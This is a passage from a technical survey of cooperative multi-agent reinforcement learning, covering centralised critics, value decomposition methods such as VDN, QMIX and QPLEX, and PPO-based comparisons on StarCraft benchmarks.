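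- In a box-pushing task, both kinds settled for a nearby goal worth 10 instead of a distant one worth 100.
- In a game where agents must catch a target at the same moment, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

These results undermine the claim that a centralised critic by itself produces cooperation or steadier policy updates. They don't show that one is useless, because the theorems assume perfect critics and in practice a critic is always learning. A centralised critic has less noisy targets because it can tell apart outcomes that a decentralised one has to average, so it may recover faster after a policy changes. Lyu and colleagues note that the values are non-stationary for both kinds of critic, and they expect a trade-off between errors in the critic and variance in the policy updates, with the better choice depending on the task. Their theorems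 also cover only shared rewards and stochastic policies trained on data from the current policies, so they don't explain away MADDPG's results against competitors.

Many centralised critics, including COMA's, use the true state instead of the agents' histories. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a critic that uses only the state can bias the gradient without limit when agents see only part of the state. In Dec-Tiger, the state already contains the tiger's position and listening doesn't change it, so a state-only critic gives the same value before and after the agents listen and can't credit listening for the information it provides. They also point out that COMA's convergence proof holds only when agents see the full state. They recommend giving the critic both histories and state, which removes the bias but adds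 variance. On most popular benchmarks, the choice of critic made little difference, partly because the agents already see most of what matters.

### Centralised critics in 2025 and 2026

Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that COMA's credit assignment is too narrow because it only considers what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. This misses rewards that a group earns together, as when three robots carry a fridge. Their method, MACA, subtracts a weighted mix of three baselines. The first averages over all agents' actions, as in MAPPO (a method with a shared state-value critic), and the second averages only over the agent's own action, as in COMA. The third averages over the actions of a group of closely related agents, which MACA identifies from the attention weights in its critic.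 None of the baselines depends on the agent's chosen action, so the expected gradient stays the same. A search procedure adjusts the weights according to how much each policy update improves the team's return.

Zhao and Xie compared MACA with six other methods on StarCraft battles, using five seeds for each. In six battles from a newer, more random benchmark, MACA won 63 to 79 percent of games and beat the best rival by 17 to 35 percentage points. In five older battles, its lead was at most 9 points. COMA won 0 to 7 percent of games in every battle. In one of the newer battles, MACA's network won only 0.3 percent of games when trained with COMA's baseline alone, but removing that baseline from MACA's mix of baselines lowered its win rate from 75.8 to 61.9 percent.

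Zhao and Xie repeat a suggestion from earlier work that relative overgeneralisation explains COMA's failure. That can't be the whole explanation, because with accurate critics MAPPO's baseline gives the same expected gradient as COMA's. The performance gap between the two methods must also come from errors in the learned critic, the variance of the updates, or how the training method uses those updates.

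*Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (McAlinden, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic with more information can also reduce variance when learners must cooperate with teammates they don't control. In the paper's example, two learners and four such teammates each pick 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all six match. In each episode, the teammates either mostly pick 0 or mostly pick 1. A critic that uses the teammates' histories can tell which type they are and subtract the reward expected with that type. When the learners pick 0 in 80 percent of rounds, this cuts the variance of the credit for picking 0 from 0.221 to 0.124. When they pick 0 in 20 percent of rounds, the same critic raises the variance to about 0.265.

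This doesn't contradict the 2021 theorem, which compares critics whose Q-values replace the return. Here the credit comes from the sampled reward, which varies with the teammates' type whichever critic is used, and the critic is a baseline that can cancel some of that variation. McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the better-informed critic reduces variance on average over training. In a hunting game and a StarCraft battle, it did at least as well as the other critic with both algorithms they tried, though some of the differences were not statistically significant.

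Researchers have also applied counterfactual credit to teams of language models, where trying alternatives takes a lot of compute because the outputs are long. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates what the team would have achieved without an agent's contribution, mostly from text the models have already generated. *COSAC* (2026) drops the critic for teams that work in sequence. It estimates every agent's credit from one batch of team runs and updates the agents from first to last.

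Other work keeps the centralised critic but changes its structure. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) addresses the problem that one agent's poor actions lower the joint Q-value, which gives agents that acted well a misleading learning signal. It builds the joint critic from one critic per agent, as in value decomposition.

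## Value decomposition with VDN and QMIX

A cooperative team's Q-value depends on the joint action, which no agent controls alone, and Q-learning has no separate actors for the agents to keep after training. Value decomposition therefore builds the team's Q-value from one utility per agent, which scores that agent's own actions based on its own history. Training adjusts the combined value, and afterwards each agent keeps only its own utility.

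### Individual-Global-Max

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave the name Individual-Global-Max (IGM) to the requirement that makes this work. Let Q(h, a) be the team's Q-value for the agents' histories h and joint action a, and let Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) be agent i's utility. Writing argmax for the action with the highest value, IGM requires that

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ))

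If IGM holds, each agent can pick its own highest-utility action without communicating, and the resulting joint action maximizes Q. IGM also reduces the computation needed for training, because the Q-learning target r + γ max Q(h′, a′) requires the best joint action at the next step. With ten agents and ten actions each, the algorithm can find that action by comparing 100 utilities instead of 10 billion joint actions.

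Another advantage of this target over an independent learner's is that it doesn't depend on how the teammates currently explore, because it uses the value of the whole team acting greedily from the next step on. If the agents see the full state and Q can take any form, the learning problem is as stationary as it is for a single central controller.

IGM can fail when agents observe different things. If one agent sees a coin and the other has to name the side that is up, the best joint action depends on the coin, but the second agent's utility can't depend on it. When all agents see the state and one joint action is best, utilities that satisfy IGM always exist, because each agent only has to rank its part of that joint action first. They are hard to learn because the best joint action isn't known in advance.

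### VDN adds up the utilities

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) use the simplest combination, a sum:

Q(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

A sum is largest when every term is largest, so IGM holds automatically. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) train all the utilities with a single team reward. Suppose two agents' utilities for their chosen actions are 3 and 5, and the episode ends with a team reward of 10. The predicted value is the sum of the utilities, 8, so the error is 2, and the update raises both utilities by the same amount, say 0.2. Two independent learners would each move their own estimate towards 10.

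The difference between VDN and independent learning matters when one agent earns a reward out of the other's sight. To an independent learner, such a reward looks like noise. In VDN, once the first agent's utility predicts the reward, no error remains to change the second agent's utility. The individual utilities are not Q-values, because VDN fits only their sum, and 0 and 8 would give the same sum as 3 and 5.

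Sunehag and colleagues also wanted to avoid what they call the "lazy agent" problem. A single learner that controls the whole team can settle on a policy in which one agent does all the work, because the other agent's exploration hinders it and lowers the team's reward.

They compared VDN with independent and centralised learners on seven tasks, built from three grid games for two agents that see only a few squares around them:

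- In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of a map and have to pass each other, sometimes through a single narrow corridor. The team scores a point whenever an agent reaches its goal.
- In Fetch, the team scores 3 when an agent picks up an object and 5 when it brings the object back. The agents do best by taking turns.
- In Checkers, one agent earns the team 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the other earns 1 and −1. The second agent should clear away the lemons and leave the apples to the first.

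Over ten runs per task, the VDN agents did much better than both the independent learners and the centralised learner, which had to choose among 64 joint actions. The lazy agent problem still appeared in Fetch with one corridor, unless the agents shared network weights. With shared weights and an input identifying each agent's role, the team learned this task perfectly. Sharing weights hurt performance in Checkers, where one agent's rewards are ten times the other's.

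In Fetch, each agent's utility mostly rose before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries, although the environment never told the agents who had earned a reward. These games suit VDN, however, because their team rewards are sums of individual scores. The team's Q-value is still not exactly a sum of local utilities, because an agent's future score also depends on whether its partner blocks the corridor.

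### QMIX uses a monotonic mixing network

IGM doesn't require a sum. It is enough that raising any agent's utility never lowers the team's Q-value. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, enforce this monotonicity condition, ∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i, with a small neural network that mixes the utilities:

Q = W₂ · f(W₁ q + b₁) + b₂

Here q is the list of the agents' utilities and f is an increasing function. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, produce the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ from the global state. Taking absolute values keeps the weights non-negative, while the offsets can have any sign.

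If the state were an ordinary input to the mixing network, the non-negative weights would also restrict its effect on the team's value. Hypernetworks let the state change the value in any way, and only the utilities have to affect it monotonically. The mixing network can approximate any monotonic function of the utilities. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer version of the QMIX paper, specifies that this holds "in the limit of infinite width".

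Training minimises the squared difference between Q and the target r + γ max Q(h′, a′, s′). The transitions come from a replay buffer, and a slowly updated copy of the networks computes the target. To find the maximum, each agent picks its best action and the copy of the mixing network evaluates the resulting joint action. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network, the hypernetworks or the state.

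Rashid and colleagues show QMIX's advantage over VDN in a two-step game. At the first step, agent 1 chooses between two matrix games. In the safe game, every joint action gives a reward of 7. The risky game gives 8 if both agents play their second action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. These rewards are monotonic but not additive. The best additive fit gives 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5 for the three outcomes, and VDN learned about 6.5, 2.3 and −1.9. VDN would have played the risky game correctly, but it valued that game below 7, so it chose the safe one and received 7. QMIX learned the rewards almost exactly and received 8.

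*QMIX: Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests QMIX on six battles in StarCraft II, with 20 runs per method. Each agent controlled one unit with a limited view, against the game's built-in opponent at medium difficulty. Independent Q-learners never learned to win consistently. VDN won most battles with five or eight marines, and QMIX matched it with eight. QMIX had its largest lead in the battles with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy. QMIX's melee units learned to block the enemy's melee units while its ranged units fired from safety.

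Removing parts of QMIX showed that it needed both the global state and non-linear mixing on the mixed teams. Without the state, non-linear mixing did about as well as VDN or slightly better. The comparison covered only Q-learning methods, not COMA or the PPO methods that researchers later tested against QMIX.

Monotonicity still rules out some team value functions. If an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same step, no single ranking of its actions is always right. In the climbing game, A should play a₀ when B plays b₀ but a₂ when B plays b₂, so QMIX can't represent the payoffs exactly.

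### A matrix game in which both methods miss the best action

Son and colleagues used a one-step game to demonstrate the problem. Two agents each choose A, B or C. The team gets 8 if both play A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. They trained VDN and QMIX on uniformly random actions, so the results don't depend on how well the agents explore. The last column of the table shows a monotonic fit that QMIX didn't find.

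| Joint action | Payoff | Best additive fit | VDN learned | QMIX learned | Better monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −6.2 | −5.4 | −8.1 | 8 |
| One plays A (4 cases) | −12 | −4.9 | −4.7 to −3.9 | −8.1 | −6 |
| Neither plays A (4 cases) | 0 | −3.6 | −3.6 to −3.0 | 0.0 | −6 |

When every joint action is equally common, the best additive fit for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the overall average. Action A averages −5.33, B and C each average −4, and the overall average is −4.44. The fitted value is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.2 when both agents play A, and −3.6 when neither does. Each agent prefers B or C, so the team earns 0 instead of the 8 it would earn if both played A.

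These row and column averages are what an independent learner would estimate against a random partner, so VDN also suffers from relative overgeneralisation here. The fit also depends on how the agents behave. If each plays A with probability p, then A averages 8p − 12(1 − p) and the other actions average −12p, so VDN ranks A highest only if p is above 0.375. The Q-learning target no longer depends on how the teammates explore, but their behaviour still determines how often each joint action appears in the replay buffer, and so how much weight its error gets in the fit. Some non-stationarity therefore returns as their behaviour changes.

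QMIX also earned 0, but monotonicity alone doesn't explain why. Its learned value of about −8 is the average of 8 and the four −12s. Assigning −8 to those five cells and 0 to the others gives a total squared error of 16² + 4 × 4² = 320. The fit in the last column is also monotonic, has an error of only 8 × 6² = 288, and would lead both agents to play A. QMIX's training therefore stopped at a worse solution than its network could represent. Probably A's low average pushed its utility below the others early in training, and small steps could not then reach the better fit without passing through worse ones.

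*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game as an example in which the best monotonic fit picks the wrong action. However, the fit it presents, which gives −12 to all five cells involving A, has a squared error of 400 and is not the best monotonic fit.

Their general claim is still correct. *QPLEX* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) made the game harder by giving a reward of 6 when both agents play B or both play C. Any monotonic fit that ranks A first for both agents has an error of at least 486. Another monotonic fit, which assigns −8 to every cell containing A, 6 to both agents playing B and 2 to the remaining cells, has an error of 344. On uniform data, the greedy actions of the best monotonic fit therefore do not earn the reward of 8, and QMIX also failed to earn it in the paper's experiment.

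### QTRAN, Weighted QMIX and QPLEX

QTRAN lets an unrestricted network learn the joint Q-value and uses the utilities only to find its maximum. The sum of the utilities has to satisfy two conditions (apart from a correction for what the agents can't see):

1. At the joint action made up of each agent's favourite action, the sum equals the joint Q-value.
2. At every other joint action, the sum is at least as high as the joint Q-value.

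The second condition works because the joint Q-value of any other action is at most its sum, which is at most the sum for the favourites, which equals their joint Q-value. The favourites are therefore the best joint action. In Son and colleagues' game, the learned sum was 8.00 when both agents played A and as high as 6.13 for a joint action that pays −12. That error of about 18 does no harm because the agents don't choose that action.

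In principle, QTRAN covers every task that satisfies IGM, but in practice it only penalises violations of the two conditions, so the actions the agents individually rate highest can still differ from the best joint action. Son and colleagues found the second condition too loose for stable training and proposed a stricter variant. For each agent, and for any fixed actions of the others, the sum must equal the joint Q-value for at least one of that agent's actions. This requires a network that evaluates all of an agent's possible actions.

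Both versions of QTRAN were tested in a predator-prey game that penalises a lone predator for catching prey. With four predators and the larger penalties, predators trained with VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. At the largest penalty, the first version of QTRAN never reached a positive reward, while the stricter one was still improving after 10 million steps.

Weighted QMIX keeps the monotonic mixing network but changes which errors count most. One scheme gives full weight to the best joint action and a small weight α to all others. The other gives full weight to joint actions whose value the mixing network underestimates, since one of them might be the best. In the harder game, with the first scheme and α = 0.1, the fit that ranks A first has a weighted error of 48.6, and the fit that does not has 264.8. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, both schemes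 recover the best joint action when the agents see the full state and the fit is exact.

The method also needs a second, unrestricted network to estimate the true joint Q-values. The first scheme can't be used exactly in large games because it requires knowing the best joint action in advance. Weighted QMIX coped much better than QMIX with long periods of random exploration, which fill the replay buffer with poor joint actions. But on the hard StarCraft map *corridor*, only ordinary QMIX with extended exploration won any games. Changing the second network's design improved Weighted QMIX's results there, so the original design was partly responsible for its poor performance.

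QPLEX builds IGM into the network itself without limiting the team's values to monotonic functions. Let Aᵢ(aᵢ) be agent i's utility for an action minus its highest utility, so that it is 0 for the favourite action and negative for the others. The team's Q-value is

Q(h, a) = V(h) + Σ λᵢ(h, a) · Aᵢ(aᵢ)

where V doesn't depend on the actions and the weights λᵢ are always positive. The favourites get V(h), and any other joint action gets less. Because each λᵢ can depend on the whole joint action, the size of the shortfall is free. In the original matrix game, set V to 8, Aᵢ to 0 for A, and Aᵢ to −1 for B and C. A weight of 20 on the agent that departs from A gives 8 − 20 = −12, and two weights of 4 give 8 − 8 = 0, so the fit is exact.

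Wang and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every function that satisfies IGM if its networks are large enough. An attention network produces the weights. Larger versions of this network learned the matrix game faster but were harder to train on complex tasks, so the researchers used a small one for StarCraft.

QPLEX's median win rate, averaged across 17 StarCraft tasks, was at least 10 percentage points higher than that of any other method tested. Weighted QMIX did about as well as QMIX overall, and QTRAN did worst. Rashid and colleagues found a different order in a predator-prey game with eight agents and a penalty for lone captures. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved it, and QTRAN solved it more slowly. QMIX failed, and so did QPLEX, which could represent the right values but didn't learn them.

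### When the best joint action changes during training

All these methods train the agents towards one best joint action at a time. Jo, Lee and Han (2026), in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is a problem because estimates of which joint action is best change as the agents explore. They tested this with a matrix game in which the reward was 8 if both agents played A, 7 if both played B and 6 if both played C. Once training had converged, they swapped the rewards for A and C. QMIX failed to find the optimum either before or after the swap. Weighted QMIX found the first optimum but did not move to the new one.

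Exploration is one reason. If two agents each pick uniformly among three actions 5 percent of the time and otherwise play A, both play C on average once in 3,600 steps. The probability that all agents play C at the same step falls exponentially with the number of agents.

Jo and colleagues' method, S2Q, trains several mixing networks in order. The first learns the best joint action. The second uses the same targets but lowers the value of that joint action with a penalty, so it learns the second-best, and so on. If the penalty cancels the 8 for A, the 7 for B becomes the highest value left. During training, the agents pick one of these joint actions, favouring higher values, and add some random exploration around it. With values of 8, 7 and 6 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. In the test, S2Q had kept C as its third choice and switched to it after the change.

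The agents must all follow the same network at each step, so S2Q needs communication during training, although the agents can act without it afterwards. It also trains several networks instead of one. Jo and colleagues report that S2Q outperforms earlier methods on StarCraft and a football simulation. The rules of a stochastic game don't change as they do in their matrix test, but Q-values do change during training as the agents learn better behaviour for later steps.

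### Mixing networks and fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains agents on a fixed set of recorded experience, without letting them try new actions. Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026), in *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that non-linear mixing can become unstable in this setting. When they trained actor-critic agents on recordings of expert behaviour in a simulated robot task, the Q-values grew exponentially with a monotonic mixing network but stayed bounded with VDN or separate critics.

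In their approximate analysis, the growth comes from the slope of the mixing network, which measures how much the team's value changes when a utility changes. If the slope multiplied by γ exceeds 1, each update can enlarge errors. With a slope of 1.2 and γ at 0.99, an error would grow about 19 percent per round, and more than 5,000-fold in 50 rounds. The actors make this worse because larger Q-values also produce larger policy updates.

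Lee and colleagues stabilise non-linear mixing by measuring the average and spread of the Q-values in each training batch and rescaling the updates, so that the size of the values no longer affects the size of the steps. The rescaling doesn't change the solution of the Bellman equation. They consider non-linear mixing worth stabilising because VDN again chose a payoff of 7 over one of 8 when they repeated the two-step game with fixed data.

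VDN isn't always stable either. In a two-state game with uniformly random data, Wang and colleagues found that the values of VDN and QMIX diverged, while those of QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX converged. VDN also did poorly on their recorded StarCraft data. These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who diagnosed the problem on expert data, because Wang and colleagues used Q-learning and a wide variety of recorded play.

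### QMIX for teams of language models

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, use QMIX to decide how three language-model agents should communicate while they solve a problem. In each round, every agent picks one of six actions:

- work alone
- send its answer to everyone
- query one other agent
- collect everyone's answers
- pass its work on for checking
- debate with a partner

The chosen actions determine who receives whose messages. After two or three rounds, a final step combines the answers. The team's reward is its accuracy minus a penalty for the number of tokens it processes. QMIX trains only the small network that chooses the actions and leaves the language models unchanged. Training used just 15 example problems each in coding, reasoning and mathematics.

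With GPT-OSS:120B as the language model, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.73 percent over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.60 percent for AutoGen, the best competing system, and 48.73 percent for a single model with direct prompting. On one reasoning benchmark, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens, while most other multi-agent systems used 4 to 24 times as many. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one agent with an adversary that gave wrong answers, Agent Q-Mix's accuracy on that benchmark fell from 92.86 to 90.00 percent, while AutoGen's fell by 10 points.

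Some of the accuracy differences come from only a few questions. Three of the seven benchmarks have only 30 questions each, and Agent Q-Mix answered three more correctly than AutoGen on two of them and three fewer on the third. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it scored 20.8 percent with a different language model. The next best systems scored 19.2 percent, a difference of four questions.

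The system also needs value decomposition less than a StarCraft team does, because three agents with six actions each have only 216 joint actions, and a single controller could score them all. Execution isn't fully decentralised either, because one network processes all the agents' observations together to compute each agent's utilities. Monotonic mixing may even suit some of these choices poorly. For example, collecting everyone's answers is probably more useful when the other agents have worked on the problem separately than when they are collecting answers too.

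## Independent PPO, MAPPO and QMIX compared in StarCraft

Researchers have compared independent learning, centralised critics and value decomposition most often on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC). In 2020 independent PPO beat QMIX on some of the hardest battles. Later work showed that such rankings depend heavily on implementation details, the choice of battles and how much the "independent" agents share.

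### The benchmark

StarCraft II is a war game in which a player normally runs an economy and commands an army. SMAC uses only small battles from the game. Each unit on one side is a separate agent, and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy units. An agent sees only what is within 9 map units of it and cannot send messages. It can move, stop or attack an enemy in range. The battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out. All agents share one reward, which by default they receive for damage, kills and victory. Researchers usually report the win rate instead, which is the share of test battles the team wins.

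Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, sort the 14 standard battles into three groups. In symmetric battles both sides have the same units, in asymmetric ones the enemy has more, and battles in the third group require a particular trick. On the map *corridor*, for example, six zealots (melee fighters) have to block a narrow passage so that 24 enemy zerglings cannot surround them.

### PPO with a local or a global critic

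John Schulman and colleagues published proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in 2017 as an actor-critic method for a single agent. PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy several times on that batch and then discards it. It therefore has no replay buffer full of transitions from the partners' old policies. Reusing a batch is only safe if the policy stays close to the one that collected it, so PPO maximises the average of a clipped objective:

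min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The advantage A measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. The clip function moves ρ to the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action half the time. If A is 1, the objective rises until the action's probability reaches 0.6 and is flat beyond that. If A is −1, the objective rises as the probability falls to 0.4 and is flat below that. If an earlier step raised the probability of this bad action, the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the next step can lower the probability again.

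In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs PPO with a critic that uses only that agent's own observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) has the same actors but gives the critic global information. After training, the agents act on the same information in both methods.

Clipping limits how much each agent's policy changes between batches, which keeps the environment closer to stationary for its teammates. The team's joint policy can still change much more, because if ten agents each make their part of a joint action 1.2 times as likely, the joint action becomes about 6.2 times as likely.

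### The 2020 study

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps against the hardest scripted opponent. IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps, was competitive with it on several others, and was generally better and steadier than independent Q-learning. The table compares IPPO's median win rates after 10 million steps with MAPPO results from another research group.

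| Battle | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Corridor* | 80 | 0 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60 | 9 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 90 | 80 |
| 3 marines against 3 marines | 100 | 100 |

They then tested IPPO with parts removed. Without any clipping, it did poorly on all six maps they tried. Clipping the policy update was essential, while also clipping the critic's update helped only on some maps. Clipping might have worked simply by slowing learning, so they also trained the unclipped version with lower learning rates, but it still did not match IPPO. They suggest that clipping suppresses the occasional disastrous updates that occur in other independent learners.

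Their second finding is less certain. Performance fell substantially on a selection of hard maps when they replaced the local critics with critics that saw the full state, but removing the central state from QMIX's mixing network is known to hurt QMIX's performance. They concluded that the value of central state information in SMAC was unclear.

The study describes its tuning as mild, but IPPO's settings varied from map to map, including the network size, batch size and number of passes over each batch.

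### Yu and colleagues' larger comparison

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested both versions of PPO on four sets of cooperative games. They reimplemented QMIX and MADDPG and gave them hyperparameter searches of the same size as PPO's. On SMAC they trained every method with six random seeds, for up to 10 million steps. A seed's score was the median of its last ten tests, each of 32 battles. The table shows the median score across seeds on seven of the 23 maps.

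| Battle | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Mixed infantry with a healer (*MMM2*) | 90.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 84.4 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 93.8 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
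| *Corridor* | 100.0 | 98.4 | 84.4 |

Most of the other 16 maps are easy enough that all three methods won over 90 percent of battles. Results also varied widely between seeds, which the medians don't show. On the hydralisk map, IPPO's standard deviation was 33 points.

MAPPO and IPPO scored about the same on every map except the one with 27 marines. This fits Lyu and colleagues' theorem that perfectly trained local and central critics give the actors the same average update. The central critic mattered more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. With two players, IPPO averaged 24.00 points and MAPPO 23.89. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.04, VDN 21.28 and IPPO 20.75. In the particle world, the two PPO methods did about as well as QMIX.

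The gap between PPO and QMIX was widest in six short football exercises, where PPO succeeded 66 to 95 percent of the time and QMIX 3 to 16 percent. The players in these exercises see the whole field, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm there.

In the 2020 table MAPPO won no battles on *corridor* and 9 percent on the hydralisk map, against 100 and 88 percent here. Yu and colleagues trace MAPPO's performance to five choices:

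- **Scaling the critic's targets.** Returns change a lot during training, so they rescale the targets by a running average and standard deviation.
- **The critic's input.** SMAC's own global state leaves out details such as which actions an agent can take. A critic that saw this state alone did worse on the harder maps than one that also saw the agent's own observation. Concatenating every agent's observation worked badly on maps with many agents.
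- **Few passes over each batch.** They recommend at most 10 on difficult tasks. With 15, MAPPO consistently learned poor policies. Using each batch whole also gave the best result on 22 of 23 maps, while splitting it into four parts failed on every map they selected.
- **Tight clipping.** Values of ε of 0.2 or more often gave worse results. A value of 0.05 slowed learning but made it more stable.
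- **Large batches.** Below a critical size, final performance was poor.

Another detail concerns dead units. Replacing the critic's input with zeros and the agent's identity once a unit had died clearly improved the results.

Yu and colleagues think that few passes and tight clipping help because they limit how fast the agents' policies change. They did not test this separately from other explanations, such as overfitting to a batch. Their explanation resembles the reasoning in convergence proofs for independent learners, where the policies change slowly so that the value estimates can stay accurate. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams often did better when the critic had a higher learning rate than the actor, which is consistent with this explanation. Most codebases set the two rates equal.

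### Updating the agents one at a time

Updates that would each help on their own can do harm when agents make them at once, as when the two drivers both switch to rushing. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a game in which two agents each draw a number from a bell curve and the team's reward is the product. The bell curves have means of −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.0625. A trust region, which limits how far a policy may move in one update, lets each agent shift its mean by up to 1.

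The first agent's partner has a positive mean, so the first agent raises its own mean to 0.75. The second agent's partner has a negative mean, so the second agent lowers its own mean to −0.75. Either change alone would bring the average reward to 0.19, but when both happen at once the average reward is 0.75 × (−0.75) = −0.56, far worse than before. If the second agent instead updates after the first, its partner's mean is 0.75, so it raises its own to 1.25. The average reward is then 0.94.

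Kuba and colleagues base their method on an identity. The advantage of a joint action equals the first agent's advantage, averaged over what the others might do, plus each later agent's advantage given the actions of the agents before it. The identity holds in every cooperative game and needs no assumption about how the team's Q-value decomposes across agents. In the climbing game with random play, the best joint action (a₀, b₀) has an advantage of 11 + 3.44 = 14.44. A's choice of a₀ contributes −2.89, and B's choice of b₀, given a₀, contributes 17.33. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage given the earlier choices, the joint advantage is positive.

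Heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO) turns this into an algorithm:

1. Collect a batch and estimate the joint advantages with one central critic.
2. Put the agents in some order and update the first with PPO's objective.
3. For each later agent, multiply every sample's advantage by the ratios ρ of the agents that have already moved, and then update that agent.

The ratios let agents that update later account for their teammates' new policies, although the data came from the old ones. The HATRPO variant limits the size of each policy change directly instead of clipping.

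The theory behind both methods guarantees that the team's expected return never falls. Each agent's contribution to the guaranteed gain is its expected advantage minus a penalty for how far its policy moves, and an agent can always get 0 by not changing its policy. The penalty's coefficient is the largest advantage times 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 when γ is 0.99. A penalty this large would keep policy updates tiny, so the practical algorithms only approximate the guaranteed procedure.

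The guarantee also covers only improvement. If A moves first in the climbing game and both agents take large steps from random play, they still get stuck at the joint action worth 7.

Kuba and colleagues reported that their methods beat IPPO, MAPPO and MADDPG on every task they tested. Zhao and Xie later found that HAPPO, one of those methods, did about as well as MAPPO in battles with five random units per side. With ten units per side, HAPPO won 18 to 22 percent of battles, while MAPPO won 40 to 53 percent.

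### Policies that see only the clock

By 2022, win rates on most SMAC maps were close to 100 percent. Ellis and colleagues suspected that the maps didn't require agents to react to what they saw, because every battle on a map starts with the same units in the same places. If the game also unfolds predictably, a fixed list of actions is enough to win.

To test this, they trained MAPPO and QMIX agents that saw only their own identity number and the time step. These are non-stationary Markov policies that ignore the state. On four maps, the MAPPO agents did as well as agents with normal observations. On others, such as 27 marines against 30, they did worse but still won often. There were only four maps on which both methods failed with these inputs. Three of those are the maps on which IPPO had beaten QMIX in 2020, so that result doesn't come from battles that a memorised sequence of actions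 can win.

SMACv2 randomizes each team's unit types and starting positions, with the team either facing the enemy or surrounded by it, and replaces the uniform sight and attack ranges with more realistic ones. The agents then don't know in advance which unit type they will have or where they will start, and clock-only policies failed on every map.

Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three seeds. QMIX generally did best. It was far ahead of MAPPO in two battles and learned faster in the others, where the final results were similar. MAPPO was still improving on several maps when training stopped, and it needed less memory because it has no replay buffer. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically. All methods won few battles when the enemy had extra units.

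In a harder variant, only the first agent to see an enemy can observe it. Neither QMIX nor MAPPO did well in this variant, so their agents did not learn to use their behaviour to tell teammates about enemies.

### Seeds, tuning and budgets

Gorsane and colleagues audited evaluation practice in the field in 2022. Ellis and colleagues report that the audit found papers at leading conferences most often used a single benchmark, and that some picked favourable maps within it. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) add in *MARL-BattleGrounds* that QMIX lost its lead over VDN when Gorsane and colleagues re-analysed results on a common selection of 6 of the 14 maps.

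Unequal tuning remains common and can decide a comparison. *Coordination Matters* (2026) ran a small search over learning rates and exploration schedules for the Q-learning methods, including QMIX, but kept a codebase's standard settings for IPPO and MAPPO. In a preliminary analysis, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found that hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks.

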